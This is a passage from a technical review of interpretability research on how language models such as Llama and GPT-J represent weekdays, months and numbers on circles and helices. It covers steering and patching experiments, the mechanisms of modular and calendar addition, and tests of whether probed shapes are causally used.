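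Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces. This idea builds on *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which Heimersheim co-authored. The paper found regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, separated by very sensitive boundaries. These regions become more defined as models grow, which fits the weak result for GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models.

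The table supports the steps better than it supports this reading. In Llama and Mistral, moving along the ring has a much larger effect between the days than at the days. But if the points between days were unlike the model's normal activations, we would expect the model to be clearly more sensitive there in every direction, and in Llama the overall difference is only 12%.

The steps also have a simpler explanation. *Activation plateaus* (2025), a forum post by Shinkle and Heimersheim, describes the same pattern when interpolating between two different input texts, where the output changes little for most of the way and then changes abruptly. If this happens between almost any two inputs, it may also happen between two nearby years or temperatures, where the points in between clearly mean something. Running the sensitivity test on such a concept would show whether the steps are specific to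 days.

### Looking for something that fills the gaps

The second half of *Spokes, not a Ring* doesn't depend on sensitivity. If the space between days means something, some text should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues tried three candidates for such text.

#### Time of day

They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different clock hours. If the ring were continuous, 24 hours would span 51.4 degrees, or about 2 degrees per hour, so 10 p.m. would lie 21 degrees past noon. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen, but the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, equivalent to less than three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

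They then tested whether the model uses these small shifts. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the activation at the day up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and calculated the average hour the model predicted next. If the ring represented time, steering by half a day should change that average by up to 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the ring removed, moved the average 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

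This result, the strongest in the paper, is close to the "midnight on Tuesday" test that Olah proposed in 2024. Llama represents the time of day, and the same experiment can change that representation, but almost all of the information is off the ring.

#### Uncertainty

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days and five levels of preference. They recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 28.

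As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. At an even split, the radius was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt made one day certain. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The average angle to the nearest day stayed at about a fifth of the gap between days. Individual activations stayed near one of the two candidate days, and once the prompt made the other day more likely, 76 to 95% of them were near that one. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

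For neighbouring days, however, the two clusters were too close together to separate clearly. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the idea is most plausible for neighbours. A model that placed "Monday or Wednesday" halfway between those days would confuse it with Tuesday, but no other day lies between Monday and Tuesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues found a related result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to add as many as 20 days, its answers became less certain. The centroids for the harder sums formed additional circles, stacked into a curved cylinder. Changes in certainty again moved the activations in a different direction from changes of day.

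#### Ordinary text

Finally, they took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the rest. At first the gaps between days seemed to be filled, because activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centre, and the centres of neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

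To find out what caused the scatter, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes in all seven days alike, but it would not hide a rotation around the ring. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. If that scatter is equal in all directions, it amounts to about 9 degrees around the ring, so the point halfway to the next day is nearly three standard deviations away.

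So the text before a day mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it. This is evidence against time of day, or any other unknown quantity, moving all the days around the ring together.

### Weighing the two sides

The two papers disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Goodfire describes the activations as seven clusters in a rough circle. Gupta and colleagues don't dispute the circle, only the idea that the curve drawn between the clusters represents anything.

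For days of the week, *Spokes, not a Ring* makes the stronger case. Steering along the curve works because the curve passes through the days in order, and the smooth transitions appear when the intervention is late. The results on time of day and ordinary text fit seven discrete states much better than a continuous scale of time.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that much of the sensitivity pattern comes from the names of the days among the possible next words. When they removed these words from the output, the signal shrank substantially, although seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared with random sets of other words. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal activations, and that the points between days depend on how one draws the curve.

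The most important limit is that the experiments covered only days, which are seven separate words. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that text generally differs from images in this way, because one image can fade smoothly into another but there is no meaningful word halfway between two words. At layer 2, the activation at "Monday" is still close to the word's embedding, so seven clusters are almost inevitable there. The more informative result is that activations in later layers didn't fill the gaps between clusters when the text gave a time.

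Other concepts may behave differently. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) showed vision-language models 11 images that changed gradually from yellow to red. The models' representations also changed gradually, even though training on text could have split them into separate groups by colour word. Modell could shift the release years that Llama 2 7B gave by moving along a learned curve for time. Months are an intermediate case because a text can name a date within a month, and the calendar dates that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley studied fill a loop. The result for days of the week therefore shouldn't be extended to months without repeating the tests.

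### Reading a probe's angle

A circular probe can return any angle, including one between two days. In Llama, such an angle is more likely to come from the surrounding text, and the evidence is against reading 25 degrees, for example, as late Monday.

For example, suppose the text shifts the whole ring by half a radius in the sine direction, which is less than the typical scatter in web text. Monday moves from (1.00, 0.00) to (1.00, 0.50), and its angle rises from 0 to 27 degrees, about halfway to Tuesday. The same shift moves Thursday from (−0.90, 0.43) to (−0.90, 0.93), and its angle falls from 154 to 134 degrees, towards Wednesday.

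Training on varied text can teach a probe to cancel part of such a shift by reading other directions, but training on 49 nearly identical prompts does not encourage this. The substitution method can correct for the shift directly by running the text with each of the seven days and subtracting the average activation before reading the angle.

Uneven spacing is another reason not to convert angles into hours. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) found that the distances between neighbouring days along a curve in Gemma 2 2B ranged from 5% to 25% of its total length, whereas even spacing would give 14%. Equal movements along such a curve can't correspond to equal amounts of time.

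The radius also needs careful interpretation. If a text is evenly split between two days, an ideal probe would return a point halfway between them, but the uncertainty experiment suggests that a real probe would often return the angle of just one of the days, at a somewhat smaller radius. So an angle that points clearly at Monday is compatible with a text that gives Monday and Wednesday equal weight.

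### Seven features for seven states

If the ring were continuous, representing it with seven SAE features would split a single quantity, and a position between two days would be spread over two features. One feature per day is a reasonable description if there are only seven states. An SAE can also represent this structure well, since each feature covers a ray from zero and each day lies roughly along a ray from the centre of the ring.

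A feature's strength would then have a natural meaning. If a text gives Monday and Wednesday equal weight, we would expect one of the two features to fire at about three quarters of its usual strength, at least at the position and layer that Gupta and colleagues studied. On a continuous ring, we might instead expect the Tuesday feature to fire. Nobody seems to have run this test on an SAE.

Real SAEs have many more features for a cycle, such as the 77 for months in Mistral 7B, than seven states would explain. Some of these features may respond to the surrounding text.

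Given the spokes, it is probably better to steer all the way from one day to the next than to stop partway. Setting the Monday and Tuesday features to half strength each puts the activation between two spokes, where a small error in either strength can change the output a lot. Turning Monday off and Tuesday fully on should put the activation near Tuesday's spoke, where the same error matters much less.

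## Whether the model does calendar arithmetic on the circle

A model that represents the days of the week on a circle could add days by rotating around it. Small networks trained on modular addition do work this way. Llama 3.1 8B, however, seems to do calendar arithmetic on a different set of circles, which represent plain numbers.

### Rotation in small networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. By studying its weights, they found that it places each number on a circle and combines the two positions with the addition formulas from trigonometry:

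cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For the days of the week, w would be 2π/7. Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97) and a shift of three days is (−0.90, 0.43). The angle-addition formulas give (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart and get almost the same score. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance, which is strong evidence that it computes with the circles.

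Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called rotation the Clock algorithm and found that some similar networks use a different one, which they named Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint lies near the centre, at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 4 and 9 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees, and doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is also 1 o'clock.

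This method is weak when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because they cancel. The midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 4 and 10 are both at the centre, although the answers are 12 and 2. The scores of a Pizza network therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs are, and Zhong and colleagues used this to identify the algorithm. In one network trained on remainders after division by 59, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

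The Clock algorithm needs to multiply its inputs, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which simple feed-forward layers compute easily. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both are versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Even in a network that only does modular addition, you can't tell from a plot of the circle which calculation the network performs.

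### Circles for plain numbers

Although plain numbers don't wrap around, each of their digits returns to 0 after 9. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that Llama 3 8B makes mistakes that reflect this. When it adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 or 100, so it is more likely to answer 823 than 834 when the right answer is 833.

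They fitted a separate circular probe to each digit, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit of a new number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. A single circular probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Probes can't pass this test by memorising numbers, which is an advantage over weekday probes trained on all seven days.

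Researchers tested whether Llama uses its circular representations of digits by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle in layer 3, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close to it. A similar edit that treated numbers as points on a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly influence the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in other forms, or has already passed on some of the information by layer 3.

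In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combine the circles with a line. They describe the activation for a number *a* as a weighted sum of *a* and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T, for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because, as *a* increases, the activation moves along the line while it goes around the circles.

On the circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 0.06 radii apart, so a little noise can turn 14 into 15. They are 0.62 radii apart on the circle with period 10 and 2 radii apart on the circle with period 2, which separates odd numbers from even ones. However, 14 and 24 fall at the same point on both of these circles, and at different points on the circle with period 100.

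In GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation at the first number of a sum with various approximations of the activation for another number. They measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer:

| Replacement activation | Largest gain in any layer |
|---|---|
| Real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
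| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix, which also has nine terms, did better than the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the order of the numbers matters. The weekday patching experiments lacked this shuffled control. On three of five other tasks, including division by 5, the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

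Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J adds with a Clock algorithm. Attention copies the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that applies the trigonometric formulas. The helix for the sum has a smaller causal role in Llama 3.1 8B, which they suspect is because Llama has a different kind of feed-forward network.

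### Two ways to add six months to August

A model could find the month six months after August by rotating halfway around the ring of months, or by adding 8 and 6 on its number circles and converting the result, 14, to February. An experiment can distinguish the two methods because 2 and 14 are the same point on the ring of months but different points on the number circles.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic on the circle. They used questions about months, weekdays and hours, in which the number to add went up to twice the length of the cycle, and compared these with plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

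The model's mistakes are evidence against rotation. It answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, as in "three months after June", but only 55% when the sum wrapped past December. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%. A rotation has no start or end, so "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". Part of the gap exists because the longest additions always wrap, but most errors were still on wrapped sums when the model added no more than one cycle.

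Llama was even worse at explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" than at the equivalent calendar questions, so it probably doesn't use a general skill for computing remainders to convert 14 to February.

### Finding where the inputs meet

To find where the model combines the month and the number, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It looks for a subspace that holds one quantity in a proposed calculation, such as the starting month:

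1. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions.
2. Take two prompts, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April". Work out the answer to the second prompt if only its starting month changed to October, which is December.
3. Patch a subspace from the October prompt into the April prompt. Adjust the subspace, but not the model, to make "December" as probable as possible, and repeat this for thousands of pairs.
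4. Test the finished subspace on new pairs and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as patching activations after transforming their coordinates into blocks, one for each quantity in the proposed calculation and one for everything irrelevant to it. The method can find the subspace that carries the month, but not the shape the months form there. With eight dimensions, the subspace could hold a ring or twelve unordered points.

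Feucht and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each quantity and task. The best results at the last token in layer 18 were:

| Task | Starting value, before the feed-forward network | Number to add, before the feed-forward network | Answer, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

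An experimenter can change the starting month and the number separately before the feed-forward network of layer 18. Immediately after that network, the success rate for changing only the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and it becomes possible to patch the answer. This is good evidence that much of the calculation happens in that one network. The inputs are harder to separate in plain addition, but the answer appears in the same place.

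The search could in principle exploit a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as it did in GPT-2, but this is less likely in the residual stream. The later experiments also reuse the subspaces on tasks they weren't trained on.

Feucht and colleagues' circular probes could not reliably recover a ring of answers at the last token before layers 22 to 25. If the model rotated a ring to get the answer, we would expect a ring of answers at layer 18.

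The probes could use only the top five principal components, which weakens this negative result. Stronger variation could hide a ring at layer 18, as it hid the ring of answer days in Mistral 7B. The case against rotation therefore depends more on experiments that move activations between tasks.

### Exchanging activations with plain sums

Feucht and colleagues took the activation from a question such as "What month is six months after August?" and patched it into an unrelated plain sum, at the last token in layer 18. They replaced only the subspaces that hold the answers to the two tasks. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the full sum from the month question, such as 14 (8 + 6), or that sum plus 100, such as 114. It would have no reason to answer 14 if the activation represented February as a point on a ring of twelve. The patch never raised the probability of a month's name.

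The patched activations also distinguish sums that lead to the same month. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching made the model answer 3 in one case and 15 in the other. Both sums would have the same position on a circle of twelve months, so this difference is the strongest evidence that the model computes a plain number before it finds the month.

When the model answers a month question incorrectly, it often gets the addition right and then fails to convert the sum to a month. Patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of these cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

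Patching works in the other direction too. When the activation from "6 + 8 =" replaced the one in a month question, the model tended to answer "February". The model made the predicted conversion at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. For months, this rate was close to its normal accuracy on comparable questions.

After the patch, the answers to weekday questions were four too high. For example, a question whose sum should be 6, counting Monday as 1, produced 10. Llama therefore seems to treat Monday as day 5. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the week has no standard numbering, whereas August is by convention month 8. They had to assume the shift of four to predict the results of patching plain sums into weekday questions. The evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months because they chose this shift after seeing some of the data.

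### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the number circles control the calendar answers. They trained Fourier probes only on plain sums. For each period T, a probe reads the cosine and sine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum, from the activation at the last token. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers then applied them to calendar questions and found that the sums formed circles with the same periods.

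The steering experiment changes the sum n to a target n′. Suppose the question is "What month is four months after March?", so n is 7, and n′ is 6. On the circle with period 10, the sum has to move from 252 degrees to 216 degrees. On the circle with period 5, it moves from 144 to 72 degrees, and on the circle with period 2, it moves from the odd side to the even side. The experimenter changes the activation at layer 18 until every probe outputs the new angle for its circle. If the model uses these circles, it should then answer "June" instead of "July".

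Steering with probes that were not trained on calendar questions had the expected effect, on average, for months, weekdays and hours. This is better evidence than steering with a calendar probe would be, because the result could not have come from a probe that had only memorised the names of the months.

But the intervention had to be very strong, so the researchers made the radius of each circle ten times its normal size. Even then, the results for individual prompts were noisy. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but mostly failed with "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues infer that steering along these directions alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation.

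Another possible reason is that the directions a probe uses to read a value can be poor directions for changing it. A stronger edit would partly make up for this, but it would also disturb other parts of the activation. The experiment shows that editing the number circles can change the calendar answer, but it doesn't show how much of the answer the circles determine at their normal size.

For weekdays, the steering used only the periods 2, 5 and 10 and worked best when Saturday counted as 0. This can be reconciled with the earlier numbering, in which Monday is 5 and Saturday is 10, because 0 and 10 fall at the same point on circles with these periods. But 5 and 15 also fall at the same point, and in this numbering 5 is Monday and 15 is Thursday, so these circles can't fully explain how the model finds the right day.

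### Twenty-eight neurons

The feed-forward network in layer 18 has thousands of neurons, each of which adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) whose directions lie largely in the subspace for the answer to plain sums. Using the same criterion, they selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

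They then switched off either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in layer 18's feed-forward network, leaving the other layers alone. For calendar questions that add at most one cycle, and for plain sums, the accuracies were:

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 on | The 28 off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
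| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of that network's contribution, and the model uses them for both calendar tasks and ordinary addition. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts must also contribute.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a neuron with period 10 that responds to 06:00 also responds to 16:00. The outputs of each group add up to an arrow in the plane of its circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point to 22 on their circles. Two of the neurons distinguish only odd from even. When the researchers switched off just these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

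Llama's feed-forward network can also multiply. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth threshold function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number to add. The Clock formulas need products of this kind, such as cos wa × cos wb.

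The model may therefore add by rotation, but on number circles instead of the ring of months. Nobody has shown that it applies the Clock formulas exactly. The Pizza method would also produce an arrow at the right angle, but the arrow would be shorter when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how later layers convert 14 to February.

### Why patching the ring still works

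Engels and colleagues' successful ring patches are compatible with addition on number circles, because they acted on the day's own token, mostly in early layers, before the addition. Replacing Monday with Friday there changes one of the numbers being added, so the ring can encode the day even if the model does the sum elsewhere.

The timing supports this. Those patches lost their effect around layers 15 to 17. Feucht and colleagues found that patching the starting day at its own token stopped working at about the same depth in Llama 3.1 8B, just before the addition in layer 18.

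Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared interventions on the starting month and on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same month prompts as Engels and colleagues. To change the starting month, they added the difference between two months' centroids at the month token, which worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. To change the answer, they added the difference between two answers' centroids at the last token, which worked mainly in the last third. Weekdays and clock times gave the same pattern. The switch comes somewhat later than layers 15 to 17, but the order is the same.

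Steering at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, moves an answer that the model has already computed. The evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B represents the starting month on one ring, the sum on number circles, and the answer on another ring. Changing either ring can change the output, but this doesn't show that the model rotates that ring.

This also makes it less surprising that the ring of weekdays behaves like seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues found. If later layers only use the ring to identify the day and look up its number, the positions between days have no function.

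Llama 3 8B got only 29 of 49 weekday sums (59%) right with the prompts of Engels and colleagues, while Llama 3.1 8B got about 92% of comparable sums right with the question-and-answer format of Feucht and colleagues. The gap is large enough that the two models may be using different methods, so the explanation isn't certain for every model.

The question is even more open for Mistral 7B. Levy and Geva note that it splits numbers into separate digits, while Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999. Both models have circles for the digits, but they may not add in the same way. Patching between month questions and plain sums in Mistral would test this. If a patch from "six months after August" made Mistral answer 14, the explanation would extend to the model with the best-studied ring. Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not generalise beyond Llama 3.1 8B. They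 also didn't test subtraction or questions about the distance between two months.

### Four claims about a shape

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, turned the gap between finding a shape and showing that a model uses it into a series of tests. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, always at the equals sign before the answer. Their list of 108 concepts includes the two numbers, their digits, the carries and the digits of the answer. For each concept, they tested four claims:

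1. Decodability: the average activations for different values differ by more than they would with shuffled labels.
2. Shape: a named shape, such as a circle or helix, explains the activations clearly better than a smooth curve that doesn't repeat.
3. Ownership: the advantage of that shape over the smooth curve grows after the researchers remove the directions of related concepts. If it doesn't, they call the shape inherited.
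4. Causal use: replacing the directions that the shape occupies with their average changes the score of the right answer by at least 0.5 more than doing the same to random directions.

In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on the product of the factors' last digits, 3 × 7 = 21. A probe trained to predict the answer's last digit could therefore succeed by decoding the 21 from the model's activations, and the circle it finds might represent that product rather than the answer.

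Without preprocessing of the activations, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept passed the first test. Kumar and colleagues tested ownership in 1,330 cases, counting each of three preprocessing methods separately. They classed 81% of the shapes as inherited and 19% as owned. None of the shapes for answer digits or carries were classed as owned.

The 81% can include shapes that the model uses. The test removes a number's digits when it examines the number, and removes the number when it examines its digits, so both shapes can count as inherited even if the model uses both. Kumar and colleagues also expected the shape for the last digit of a product to count as inherited, because a related concept fully determines that digit. They acknowledge that the removal can delete directions that belong to the concept itself, and that leaving a related concept off the list can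 cause the opposite error.

Whether a shape is owned or inherited also makes little difference to whether the model uses it. The outputs depended on 41% of the owned shapes and 42% of the inherited ones. A model can evidently compute with a shape that it represents only through other concepts.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much of a probe's effect comes from the shape. Removing all the directions that the probe had found, typically nine, lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Removing only the directions that the shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or about 61% as much. For addition, the share was 70% in GPT-J but only 32% in Llama. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the helix for the sum matters less in Llama. These results also mean that when patching a probe's whole subspace succeeds, much of the effect may come from something other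 than the shape in the plot.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, in large part because passing required meeting several strict thresholds at once. About 32% of the cases reached the highest grade for shape, 19% were owned and 42% affected the output. If these results were unrelated, about 33 cases would pass all three, slightly fewer than the 46 observed. One of the 46 is the sum of the tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20. Its shape became clearer after the researchers removed the two digits, and removing the shape's directions reduced accuracy by 35.5 points.

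Kumar and colleagues didn't test calendar questions, but the ownership test would be useful there. At the last token, the answer month depends entirely on the sum, so a probe for February could be detecting 2 and 14 on the number circles. At the month's own token, the month ring might overlap with a representation of August as 8. An experimenter could learn the number directions from plain sums, remove them from the calendar activations, and check whether the ring remains. Learning them from the calendar prompts wouldn't work, because "August" and "8" would label the same activations, so removing one would remove the other.
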